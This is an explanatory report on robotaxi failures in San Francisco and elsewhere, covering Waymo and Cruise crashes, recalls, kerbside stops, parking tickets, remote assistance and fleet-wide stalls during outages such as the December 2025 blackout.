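Futurism and InsideEVs report that a worker got into the car standing sideways and moved it, but IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* reports that the worker opened the driver's door and the car then reversed by itself. Waymo said its roadside team drove the vehicles back to the depot manually, which fits the first account better. Once the sideways car had moved, the other car set off on its own, then stopped again.

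### Too close: a utility pole

Robotaxis can also hit objects at the edge of the road. On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over. The crash happened in the late morning at 8 mph, and the pole was on the right side of the alley, according to a copy of the federal crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software on all 672 of its cars capable of driverless operation.

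Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for a crash like this.

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no "hard road edge" between it and the surface that cars can drive on.
- The car's perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it.
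- Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have steered around.

The first condition concerns the map, which included this pole in the drivable area. A kerb normally separates poles from traffic, but alleys often have none. The second condition concerns the live sensors. Waymo doesn't define the damage score in the filing, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. Without such an estimate, a robotaxi would brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags. If that reading is right, the sensors detected the pole, but the software misjudged how much damage hitting it would do. The fourth condition implies that a rubbish bin beside the pole might have prevented the crash.

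Clearance therefore depends on whether the map or the software marks an object as something to avoid, as well as on measured distance. In this case, both failed to mark the same object. Waymo updated the software across the fleet by 3 June, and by 6 June every car had a corrected map with hard edges drawn beside poles.

Safe Autonomy's *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) points to a wider difficulty with manoeuvres that end a trip abnormally. The car sometimes makes them because equipment has failed, so it may have to find a safe place to stop while its sensing is impaired. Nothing suggests a malfunction in the Phoenix crash.

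### Gates, chains and the federal inquiry

Eight days before the pole crash, NHTSA had opened an inquiry into Waymo's driving. The opening notice, *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), cites 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes and none with injuries. In some, Waymos hit gates, chains or parked vehicles. In others, they drove in opposing lanes with oncoming traffic nearby or entered construction zones. NHTSA learned of the crashes from Waymo's mandatory reports and found some of the other incidents in public sources. In its June letter, the agency wrote that several of the collisions were with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

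The inquiry led to a second recall, in May 2025, covering 1,212 cars. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024 that NHTSA had asked about, and nine more that Waymo itself reported, the last on 11 December 2024. None injured anyone. The filing attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded, but does not give the number for each cause.

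A chain across a driveway is hard for sensors to detect because it is so thin. It is also hard to handle with lane-based rules, since the surface on both sides looks drivable and the chain is often absent during the day. Waymo said it had identified the problem before NHTSA's inquiry began. It released new software on 7 November 2024 and finished installing it across the fleet on 26 December. The last collision happened between those dates, and it is unclear from the filing whether that car had the new version. Waymo claims that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but gives no rate before or after.

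NHTSA closed the inquiry in July 2025, after 14 months, and took no further action, citing the two recalls and its own analysis of the data, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). By then it had found 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of them with an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The increase from 22 reports is weak evidence that the driving got worse, because the June letter had asked Waymo for every similar incident since July 2021 and the fleet was growing throughout.

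### Cruise cars in an Austin bike lane

Cruise's cars crossed lane edges too. Cyclists in Austin, Texas, noticed this within weeks of the company removing its safety drivers there in late December 2022. Robert Foster was riding near the University of Texas in January 2023 when a driverless Cruise car drifted into the bike lane. He stayed at the junction to see whether it would happen again. He told Fortune (*Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers*, 2023) that within minutes another car and then a third turned left into the same bike lane. KVUE, a local television station, described his video of a car making a wide turn into the lane and continuing along it.

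Other people reported similar things downtown. One KVUE viewer sent in a video of a Cruise car that couldn't settle on a lane. Graham (2023) reports in *Is GM-Backed Driverless Car Really Road-Ready?* that Marshall Geyer, also a cyclist, filmed one that signalled and veered into the opposite lane. These witness accounts, some with video, cannot show how often Cruise's cars made such mistakes, because people don't tend to film a car that turns into the correct lane.

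Foster's account is still informative because several cars made the same error in the same place. Unlike human drivers, robotaxis share a map and a program, so the same error can recur across cars. Cruise's reply that it was "reviewing our lane-mapping in that area" suggests a problem with the map, which may have put the boundary in the wrong place or failed to mark the lane as a bicycle lane.

Cruise also said the car would not have entered the bike lane if a cyclist had been in it. That is plausible, since the software checks for objects separately from lane markings. But this is less reassuring for a cyclist coming up from behind, who expects the lane to stay free of cars.

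### Stopping in the traffic lane

A taxi also has to come close to the edge of the road to let people in and out. For much of its time in San Francisco, Cruise avoided this by stopping in the traffic lane, where a car waiting for its passenger obstructs the drivers behind it like any other double-parked vehicle.

The best early evidence comes from a review by the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the city's streets and buses, and two other city bodies. They examined every stop in two promotional videos of driverless rides that Cruise published in November 2021. SFMTA's *Comments on Cruise Application for Driverless Deployment Permit* (2021) counts 14 pick-ups and drop-offs, all in a traffic lane, and concludes that none was lawful.

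In the first video, Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt waits beside an empty passenger loading zone, marked by a white kerb. The car stops in the traffic lane across the street, and Vogt crosses the road to reach it. At another stop, there is free legal kerb space just before and just after where the car halts. In several videos, a passenger gets in or out on the side facing moving traffic.

The count may include one ride twice, because the first ride in each video begins on the same block of California Street and ends on the same block of Divisadero. That would leave 12 separate stops. Two promotional videos are also a poor sample of Cruise's driving, though the company presumably didn't publish its worst rides.

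California law requires vehicles to stop within 18 inches (46 cm) of the kerb, but allows commercial vehicles to stop further out where "reasonably necessary" to load or unload passengers. Cities may cancel that exception in business districts by posting signs, and San Francisco has done so in many. According to SFMTA's *San Francisco’s Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Cruise LLC’s Application* (2022), Cruise argued that the exception covered a stop in the traffic lane even when the passenger was standing in a white passenger loading zone. The city called this absurd. The city's reading seems more natural, since a stop in the lane is hard to call necessary when the loading zone is empty.

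By the time of that filing, in May 2022, the city had looked at 75 videos showing at least 85 stops. It found no pick-ups at the kerb, even where there was plenty of room. The videos included rides by General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, and the former mayor Willie Brown. Many came from Cruise's own staff, so the sample again isn't random, but there is little doubt that the cars usually stopped away from the kerb.

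The city inferred that Cruise had not built its cars to recognise legal kerb zones or manoeuvre into them. The videos are consistent with that explanation, but also with a choice to stop in the lane because it was quick. Pulling in is difficult. A typical San Francisco parking space is 20 feet (6.1 m) long, which is 1.4 m longer than Waymo's Jaguar. The car must also bring its side within 46 cm of a kerb where people may be standing, and later find a gap in traffic to leave. Mistakes can be serious, as in October 2023, when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

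The city agreed in its 2021 letter that human drivers often make such stops too, and noted in its 2022 filing that they had received more than 80,000 parking citations for them in recent years. But it argued that a company shouldn't program a common human offence into every car it owns. It expected the effects to grow with the fleet. Cruise had applied to run 30 cars at night, but had shown its investors plans for rapid growth. On a street with one lane each way, each stop either halts the traffic behind or pushes drivers over the yellow line. Wheelchair users need the kerb most, so a service that never stops there is of little use to them.

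California's regulators accepted that stops in the lane "introduce safety risks", and gave Cruise its paid permit the following month all the same.

### What the 18-inch rule records

The California Public Utilities Commission required companies with permits for paid service to report how many pick-ups and drop-offs took place more than 18 inches from the kerb. The count covers only stationary cars, and a car 20 inches from the kerb counts the same as one in the middle of the street.

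The reports at first gave quarterly totals, with some detail by census tract, so nobody could tell the time of day or exact place of a stop. In November 2024 the commission ordered companies to report each incident separately, with its time and location. For each ticket, companies must now state whether the car got it during a pick-up or drop-off, counted from five seconds before the car arrives to five seconds after it leaves. When a robotaxi gets stuck for two minutes or more, the report must also show whether it was more than 18 inches from the kerb or blocking a traffic lane, bike lane or crosswalk. Ordinary passenger stops don't count as getting stuck, even if the car holds up the street for three minutes while someone loads a pushchair.

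### Waymo's parking tickets

Waymo's parking tickets are the best public measure of where its cars stop. San Francisco officers issued 589 in 2024, totaling $65,065 in fines. The number has risen steeply since, according to city data in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026).

| Period | Tickets | Tickets a week | Approximate fleet | Tickets per car per year |
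|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 11 | 300 | 2 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 80 | 800 | 5 |
| 1 January to 19 July 2026 | 4,131 | 145 | 1,200 | 6 |

The last column is a rough calculation. The 2024 fleet figure comes from Carscoops (2025), which counted more than 300 cars early in 2025. The other two fleet figures are Gazetteer SF's for the whole Bay Area in August 2025 and summer 2026. Some of those cars work outside the city, so the true rate per car in San Francisco is probably higher in the later years.

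Weekly tickets grew about thirteenfold while the fleet grew about fourfold, so Waymo's growth, the cause given in Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026), explains only part of the increase. Each car probably also makes more trips now, since Waymo served only people from a waiting list in San Francisco until it opened to everyone in June 2024 (The Washington Times, 2025). Officers may also have become more willing to ticket cars with nobody inside to move them. The data don't show how much each cause contributed.

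Tickets remain rare compared with rides. If half of Waymo's roughly 357,000 weekly rides in California were in the Bay Area, the summer's rate was about one ticket per 1,200 rides. But an officer has to be there to write a ticket, and most stops in a traffic lane last only about a minute.

Of the tickets from 2024, 138 were for ignoring street-cleaning hours, which suggests that some cars were ticketed while waiting between trips rather than picking up passengers. Dnistran (2025), in *Waymo’s Robotaxis Racked Up $65,000 In Fines Just In San Francisco*, reports 124 for obstructing traffic. From January 2025 to July 2026, the largest group, 2,038 of 8,309, was for stopping in stands, the kerb spaces that the city reserves for buses and certain other vehicles. Cars were also ticketed for double parking and blocking bike lanes.

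Three places account for about 15% of the tickets: 85 North Point Street, near Fisherman's Wharf (577), 150 Beach Street (369) and a stretch of Drumm Street in the Financial District (288). Electrek attributes this to the software repeatedly making the same choice at busy spots with little legal kerb space. The pattern resembles the Austin bike lane, where one car after another made the same turn. However, officers may also patrol tourist areas more often. If Electrek is right, Waymo could avoid a good share of the tickets by changing its pick-up points at a few addresses.

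Waymo says it pays the tickets "like any other driver" and is working with the SFMTA on the problem. The fines, at about $115 each, are too small to make the company fix it. Electrek quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman as saying the money "is nothing to Waymo".

Tickets also provide almost no evidence of how the cars behave while moving. An officer can leave a parking ticket on an empty car, but according to the city's 2022 filing, California's procedure for most moving offences assumed a driver who could show a licence and sign the citation. An unsafe lane change cost a human driver $238 and added a point to their licence, but there was no penalty for a driverless car. According to Bindley, police stopped a Waymo one night in September 2025 after it made a U-turn beneath a sign forbidding it. One officer walked up to the driver's window, which rolled down, and a Waymo employee spoke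 to him through a speaker.

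## What makes a single robotaxi stop and wait for help?

A robotaxi held up by a van or a narrow street often gets past without help. When its software can't find a way through, or can't identify what its sensors detect, the car can send a question to remote assistance, the company staff who advise the cars from a distance. The fullest public descriptions of that exchange come from Waymo, in its blog post *Fleet response* (2024) and its letter of 17 February 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator who had asked seven companies, including Aurora and Tesla, how they use remote staff.

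### From doubt to a request

Suppose a Waymo car reaches a row of traffic cones that could be closing either of two lanes. The software has to decide whether to act on its best guess or ask for help. Waymo has not published its criteria, but the choice resembles the one behind a double-parked van. Asking causes a short delay, while a wrong guess could put the car among road workers. If the wrong guess is 500 times as bad as the delay, the car should ask whenever it estimates more than a 1 in 500 chance of being wrong. A robotaxi that follows this rule stops and asks even when it is 99% sure, though a human driver that confident would go.

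According to the letter, Waymo's cars may also request help even when they could confidently proceed, and in most cases the software resolves the question before a person responds. In the cones example, another vehicle might drive through the open lane and clear up the uncertainty.

Whether the car keeps driving while it waits for help seems to depend on the question it has asked. Waymo stresses in its letter that the car keeps driving and deciding for itself. But in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that when a junction's traffic lights have lost power, the car is supposed to treat it as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a person to confirm that it may go. In that case the answer works as permission, and the car stays where it is until somebody replies, possibly in a traffic lane.

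The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith doubts that such a pause is good enough. In the industry's standard classification, a level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a person taking over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wrote that he didn't know what Waymo's software does while it waits for help. If the car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, he would accept the level 4 label. He has argued for four years that the standard should set minimum requirements for that condition. Companies might then be unable to count a halt in the middle of a junction.

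### What the person at the other end can do

Waymo's system sends each request for help to a free remote agent with the right certification, who then returns to a common pool rather than watching a particular car. The agent sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a 3D view of what the car has detected, and can rewind the recording to see what led up to the request.

Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a passenger has got out or whether the cabin is clean. For the cones, the agent would say which lane they close. Agents can also suggest a lane or, in the hardest cases, draw a path for the car. In Waymo's example, a car on a blocked, narrow street has to make room for a truck. The software normally keeps the car off private driveways, but the agent's suggestion let it use one. An agent can therefore help by supplying a fact or by widening the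 choice of places the car may go. The second kind of help matters when the car's own limits rule out every path.

Agents can't steer, brake or accelerate. Waymo has built one tool that comes close to letting them do this, for a car that has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained agent could prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

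Tesla, by contrast, said in its reply to Markey that remote staff may take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort, starting at 2 mph or less and going no faster than 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services. Waymo doesn't allow remote driving, partly because it is far more sensitive to connection delays than remote advice is. When advice fails, someone has to travel to the Waymo car.

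Waymo says its remote agents answer in seconds on average, including the time they take to look at the scene. That average probably reflects many easy confirmations. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, estimates that a remote worker may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated scene. The worker may have to check whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or whether something is under its tyres.

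### Whether the car takes the advice

The car checks advice before acting on it. The newsletter Changing Lanes gives the example of an agent who tells a car that the right lane is closed and the left one open. The software then checks whether the left lane is clearly visible and empty. If the advice doesn't match what the sensors detect, the car can request help again or reject the advice. Waymo has published a video in which a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it, and moves once the road is clear.

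This check works well for paths, because the sensors can see whether a path is free. It works much less well when the car asks about a fact it couldn't establish itself. Koopman's *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* recounts a case in San Francisco in which a remote worker told a Waymo that a red light was green. The car entered the junction and got into a mishap with a vehicle that had the right of way. Nobody was seriously hurt. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that federal crash investigators found another Waymo had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. All seven companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

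Cases like these add to a dispute over whether remote staff are drivers. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that their guidance is "just one additional input" (Tangermann, 2026, *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*). Koopman replied in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an accelerator pedal is also one input among many. Koopman's argument is stronger than Peña's for the traffic light, because the colour the worker reported decided whether the car went. It is weaker when an agent suggests a path and the car waits for a cyclist before taking it.

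### When advice doesn't free the car

A Waymo may stay put even after an agent has answered, if its software determines that stopping is safest. It may set off again later by itself. Otherwise, Waymo's roadside team retrieves it manually, by driving, towing or otherwise removing it. Sometimes a police officer moves the car first, as in Austin in early 2026, when an officer drove away a Waymo that was blocking an ambulance, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

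Few long stops seem to end in a retrieval. Waymo reported in its filing to the commission that during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, over 96% of its cars' stops of two minutes or more in the affected area ended with the car driving on by itself. Many cars that day were waiting for staff to answer, so the share on an ordinary day could be quite different.

Three cases show what a failed exchange between the car and the staff looks like from the street, but not what the two sides communicated.

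In May 2021 a driverless Waymo minivan got stuck because of a few traffic cones at a junction in Chandler, Arizona. Its passenger, Joel Johnson, filmed the ride for his YouTube channel. The Verge (2021) reported that Waymo sent a roadside crew, but as the crew arrived, the van began to drive away. It then pulled over and completely blocked a three-lane road, which a remote worker acknowledged to Johnson.

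The software sensibly keeps looking for a way forward while it waits, but the awkward result is that it may find one just as somebody walks up to the car. Remote workers presumably could not hold the van in place, or they would have done so. Three years later, Waymo still used an unusual arrangement of cones as its example of what might prompt a question from a car.

Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes the second and longest case, from a video posted on 20 May 2026. A woman said she sat behind two Waymos at a traffic light for 50 minutes while the light repeatedly turned green. At one point one of the cars reversed, and she eventually called 911. She mentioned about ten cycles of the light, which would normally take 10 to 20 minutes, so she either overestimated the wait or stopped counting.

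Even 20 minutes is a very long wait when the help system normally responds in seconds. Perhaps the cars never sent a request for help, or they sent one but couldn't act on the response, or a crew was still driving to them through traffic. Waymo didn't comment. A single fault could explain why both cars stopped if one was waiting behind the other, as in the line on Brannan Street.

Witnesses filmed Waymos getting stuck over several days while turning right at Washington and Robertson boulevards in Culver City, near Los Angeles, according to FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*. The station sent a reporter there on 4 March 2026. Drivers behind the stuck cars had to change lanes. Some residents blamed the software and others suspected recent changes to the road. Waymo had not replied to the station, and the cause remains unknown. But stalls by different cars at the same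 corner suggest a lasting problem there, such as an error in the map or a kerb that the software misjudges. An agent who helps one car round the corner does not fix that problem for the next one. If each car did ask for help, though, Waymo's records should have shown the cluster within a day or so.

### How many staff, and how often they help

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars. By August the fleet had grown by about a third. Half the agents on duty in February were in Arizona and Michigan, and half were in two cities in the Philippines. An Event Response Team that works only from the United States handles more serious jobs, such as dealing with collisions, police and tow trucks.

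Waymo refused to tell Markey how often its cars request help, calling the figure a trade secret. It said only that the rate per mile had fallen materially over time. The other six companies also withheld their figures. Understanding AI's *Waymo reveals key stat 70 people oversee its 3000 vehicle fleet* treated the number of agents, 70, as a clue to how often the cars request help, and called that number surprisingly small.

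The ratio of 43 cars to an agent is weaker evidence of how often cars get help than it looks, because it counts cars that are parked or charging. Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, according to *Advice, not control* (2026). If they averaged 15 mph, which is a guess, about 1,600 would be moving at any moment, or 23 for each agent. Cars could then be receiving help for up to 4.4% of their driving time if every agent were busy all the time. The share would be about 2% if agents were busy half the time, and lower still if cleaning checks and collisions took up much of their day.

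Cruise did publish a share, and it falls in the same range. The company released its figures during a dispute in November 2023, weeks after California suspended its permits. The New York Times had reported that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that they intervened every 2.5 to five miles, in a passage quoted by Nexa (2023), an Italian mailing list on technology. Many readers took this to mean that people were secretly driving the cars. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, responded on the website Hacker News, and the company gave more detail to CNBC for *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023).

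| | The New York Times' report | Cruise's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between sessions | 2.5 to 5 miles | 4 to 5 miles |
| What happens then | Workers intervene | The car opens a session, often before it knows whether it needs help |
| Share of driving time | Not given | 2% to 4% |
| Staff | 1.5 operations workers of all kinds per car | One remote agent for 15 to 20 driverless cars |

The two staffing figures measure different things, because the newspaper counted the whole operations staff. Cruise's numbers are also consistent with each other. If its cars averaged 10 mph, a session every four to five miles would mean one every 24 to 30 minutes. If sessions took up 2% to 4% of the time, each would last roughly 30 to 70 seconds, and an agent looking after 15 to 20 cars would be in a session for 30% to 80% of a shift.

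How much the cars depended on these sessions remains in dispute. Vogt wrote that the cars resolved many of them before a person looked, and that many others were quick requests to confirm it was all right to proceed. He didn't say how often a person's answer changed what a car did. Cruise also said that staff answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds, so a car that solved its own problem before anyone looked must have done so very quickly, unless "answered" only meant the call had connected.

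The share of time a robotaxi spends under assistance is a poor measure of how much it depends on people. A car that needed a five-second confirmation at one awkward junction on each trip would spend well under 1% of its time under assistance, yet it couldn't finish a single trip without a person.

Opinions differed on whether this mattered. The commentator Brad Templeton, who worked on Google's car project in its early years, argued in Forbes' *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* that frequent requests are not a safety problem and don't stop the business from being profitable. Koopman, usually a critic of the industry, also thought it should not have been a scandal. Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told CNBC that having people on call was standard in the industry. She was more worried about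 how companies use them, and gave the example of an air traffic controller who falls asleep on the job. She also wanted to know whether the car that dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 had called for help, but Cruise declined to say.

### When the car doesn't ask

Remote assistance can help a car only if the car requests it. Koopman's main objection to this arrangement is that the software often fails to detect when it needs help. Machine learning picks up patterns from examples, and a system that meets something unlike its examples may still produce a confident answer because it cannot detect that the pattern no longer applies. In a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, he described the result as "overconfidence and spectacularly stupid failure".

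The industry calls such situations edge cases. Koopman defines them as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common on the street. His team once found that a vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction zones. He also cites wet concrete, which robotaxis from two companies have driven into. Familiar things in a new combination can cause trouble too. A car trained on thousands of signs, poles and people may still fail to treat a stop sign in a road worker's hand differently from one on a fixed post.

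Making a car more cautious isn't enough to solve this, as a rough example shows. Suppose a car encounters 100,000 ordinary scenes and 100 new ones. In 50 of the new scenes, its confidence drops and it requests help. In the other 50, it is as confident as it usually is in ordinary traffic. To catch half of those 50, the company would have to raise the confidence required to proceed without help so far that the car also requested help in half of the ordinary scenes. That would add 25 useful requests and 50,000 unnecessary ones, and many more cars would be stopped in the street, waiting for help.

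More training data helps, but slowly. Suppose there are a million kinds of odd situation, each of which turns up on average once in 100 million miles. A car would meet one of them about every 100 miles. After 200 million miles of data collection, about 14% of the kinds would still never have appeared, and a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet these unseen kinds more than 5,000 times a week. These numbers are invented. Koopman argues that real streets have a similar long tail of events that are individually rare but common in total.

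In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were returning to San Francisco when their Waymo entered a construction zone on a freeway, swerved through the cones and accelerated to freeway speed in the closed lane. Slade told the New York Times that he pressed the support button and that nobody answered until the car had left the freeway on its own. It isn't clear from his account whether the car had contacted remote staff, but it drove as if the lane were open. Waymo recalled its software some weeks later, and in November it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

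Koopman also warns companies against trying to reduce the number of requests. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen, which could happen because the cars handle more situations well or because they ask for help less often in situations where they should.

Waymo disputes that its failures are mounting. Its spokesperson Sandy Karp told the New York Times that the rate of edge cases was falling as the company expanded and that its recent recalls were proactive. Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion into new cities, said the goal was for the cars to handle edge cases "regardless if we've seen them before". He also said the cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

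The crash record is the strongest part of this reply, but it is evidence for a slightly different claim. A car can misread a new situation and still avoid hitting anyone, because its collision avoidance doesn't depend on understanding why a lane is closed. So the cars could have few serious crashes and still often fail to notice when they are in a situation they can't handle. Karp's falling rate would be more relevant, but Waymo hasn't published it.

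Koopman's argument also has a weakness. He holds that, barring an equipment defect, any mistake a robotaxi makes is by definition an edge case, so no incident could count as evidence against his argument. Waymo could instead test how often a car that made a mistake had asked for help beforehand, because it logs every exchange between its cars and its agents.

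## Why do many robotaxis stop at the same time?

On a few occasions, dozens of robotaxis have stopped in San Francisco within the same hour. If each of 800 cars spent 0.5% of its time stuck, for reasons unrelated to the other cars, about four would be stuck at any moment, and the chance of 20 or more being stuck at once would be about one in 100 million. So when 20 cars stop together, they almost certainly share a cause.

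A company's robotaxis share much more than human taxi drivers do. They depend on the same data link and the same remote staff. They run the same software, so a dark traffic light or a dense crowd tends to affect every car in the same way.

### When Cruise lost contact with its cars

On the evening of 18 May 2022, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes while the cars were stopped in the street, according to internal documents described in WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). Staff couldn't see where the cars were, talk to riders or remotely steer stopped cars to the side of the road. A Cruise spokesperson said the cars had been able to pull over by themselves. The documents are probably better evidence, since Cruise wrote them for its own use.

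It happened again on 28 June, when nearly 60 cars lost contact with a Cruise server and stopped over a 90-minute period. Around midnight, Calvin Hu pulled up at a junction near Golden Gate Park behind two Cruise cars, with a third in the next lane. When the light turned green, none of them moved. Several more Cruise cars then stopped behind him, trapping him, another driver and a paratransit bus, which carries disabled passengers. After a few minutes Hu escaped by driving over the kerb of the central reservation.

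Elsewhere that night, as many as 20 Cruise cars stood at the corner of Gough and Fulton streets for about two hours, according to an eyewitness in the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022). The Drive, relying on a Reddit post, reported that the first Cruise employee took about 20 minutes to arrive and put out warning triangles. Six or seven staff eventually moved the cars by hand. Publicly, Cruise said only that a problem had made some vehicles "cluster together".

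A robotaxi can stop when it loses its connection to a server, even though its driving software runs on board and can follow a lane without help. California requires operators to certify that they have a two-way link to each driverless car. Without one, nobody can respond to the car's requests for help or speak to its passengers. Cruise programmed its cars to pull over with their hazard lights on when they had a technical problem. Presumably the software treated a lost link as such a problem, and a car with nowhere to pull over stopped where it was.

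That rule is reasonable for one car with a broken modem, but when a server fails, the rule stops every car that depends on that server. At the same time, the staff who would normally move the cars lose the ability to do so.

The cars may have clustered because the whole fleet was routed onto the same quiet streets, which would have put several near the same corner when contact dropped. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who rode in Cruise's cars that May, noticed that one went at least 11 blocks out of its way, apparently to avoid crowded roads. The same month, another driver got stuck behind four stopped Cruise cars at the junction where Hu was trapped weeks later.

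An anonymous Cruise employee wrote to the CPUC in May 2022, alleging that the company lost contact with its cars "with regularity". The commission approved Cruise's permit for paid rides just over two weeks after the May outage. It would not tell WIRED whether it had considered the letter.

Cruise had another mass stall on 11 August 2023, one day after the CPUC voted to let both companies sell rides around the clock. As many as 10 of its cars stopped on Grant Avenue in North Beach and blocked traffic for about 20 minutes, according to InsideEVs' *Cruise AV Robotaxis Block SF Street, Connectivity Issues Blamed*. Cruise said a large festival had used up wireless capacity and delayed its connection to the cars. Police also said the crowd at the festival, Outside Lands, had disrupted phone service. The festival takes place in Golden Gate Park, several miles from North Beach, so the explanation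 seems incomplete.

Aaron Peskin, then president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, warned that the cars could clog the streets whenever phone service failed, including in a power cut or natural disaster, when emergency vehicles would need to get through. Cruise had stopped operating by the time a big power cut hit, but Waymo had more than 800 cars in the area.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

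On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark, and a Waymo car that reaches a dark light sometimes waits for remote staff to confirm that it may go.

Waymo's CPUC filing and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represent the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, together give a fairly detailed timeline.

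| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo's cars begin to detect dark traffic lights |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power; city dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual volume and answers slow down |
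| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the recall |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports to the city about robotaxis peak |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out |

Waymo said that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had 1,593 stoppage events, defined here as stops of two minutes or more that a car cannot end without outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on, and staff or first responders retrieved the rest by hand. That means at most 63 retrievals, consistent with the figure of at least 63 that SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gave after a hearing in March 2026.

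Some accounts reported the number of stops as the number of cars. The Star's reprint of a New York Times report says nearly 1,600 Waymos froze for at least two minutes, and SFCTA says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The area had only 829 cars, so they averaged about two long stops each, and some presumably had many more than others.

The 96% also includes any car that waited ten minutes for an agent's answer and then drove through the junction, so not all of them necessarily freed themselves. Waymo's filing doesn't give the length of the stops, and at the March hearing the company's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

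Waymo's main caveat was that not all 1,593 stops had to do with dark traffic lights, since some cars may have been held up by congestion, erratic drivers, a crowded merge or another stationary vehicle. Waymo also noted that, without an expert reviewing each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it got. Both points are fair, and they mean the total overstates the number of cars stuck because of dark lights. The obvious correction would be to subtract the number of stops on a normal Saturday, but Waymo keeps its regular stoppage figures confidential.

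The city's count is a rough substitute. The city recorded 42 separate incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It counted several calls about the same car as one incident and left out general complaints that gave no location. People may be quicker to report a stalled car during an emergency, but city staff were too busy to log many of the cases they handled.

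### How a help desk falls behind

Waymo's cars encountered unlit traffic signals for about five hours before the requests for help became unmanageable. One possible reason for the delay is daylight. The sun sets in San Francisco shortly before 5 p.m. in late December, and after dark it is harder to see an unlit signal or tell what other drivers intend to do at a junction without working lights. Another possible reason is that a help desk can seem to be coping until it is almost at capacity.

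Suppose that 800 cars are on the road and each has to ask for help after every 4 minutes of driving. If all 800 were driving, they would send 200 requests a minute. With 70 staff who each take 30 seconds per request, only 140 requests can be cleared a minute, so a queue would form.

The queue doesn't grow forever, because waiting cars don't run into new problems. It stops growing when the cars still driving send 140 requests a minute. At one request per car every 4 minutes, that takes 140 × 4 = 560 cars, which leaves 240 stopped. With 140 of them released each minute, the average stop lasts 240/140, or about 1.7 minutes, including the half minute of help.

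If conditions get worse and each car sends a request after 2 minutes of driving, the number of cars driving levels off at only 280, and the other 520 are stopped for about 3.7 minutes each.

| Driving time between requests | Cars driving | Cars stopped | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 762 | 38 | 0.5 minutes |
| 5.2 minutes | 730 | 70 | 0.5 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 560 | 240 | 1.7 minutes |
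| 2 minutes | 280 | 520 | 3.7 minutes |

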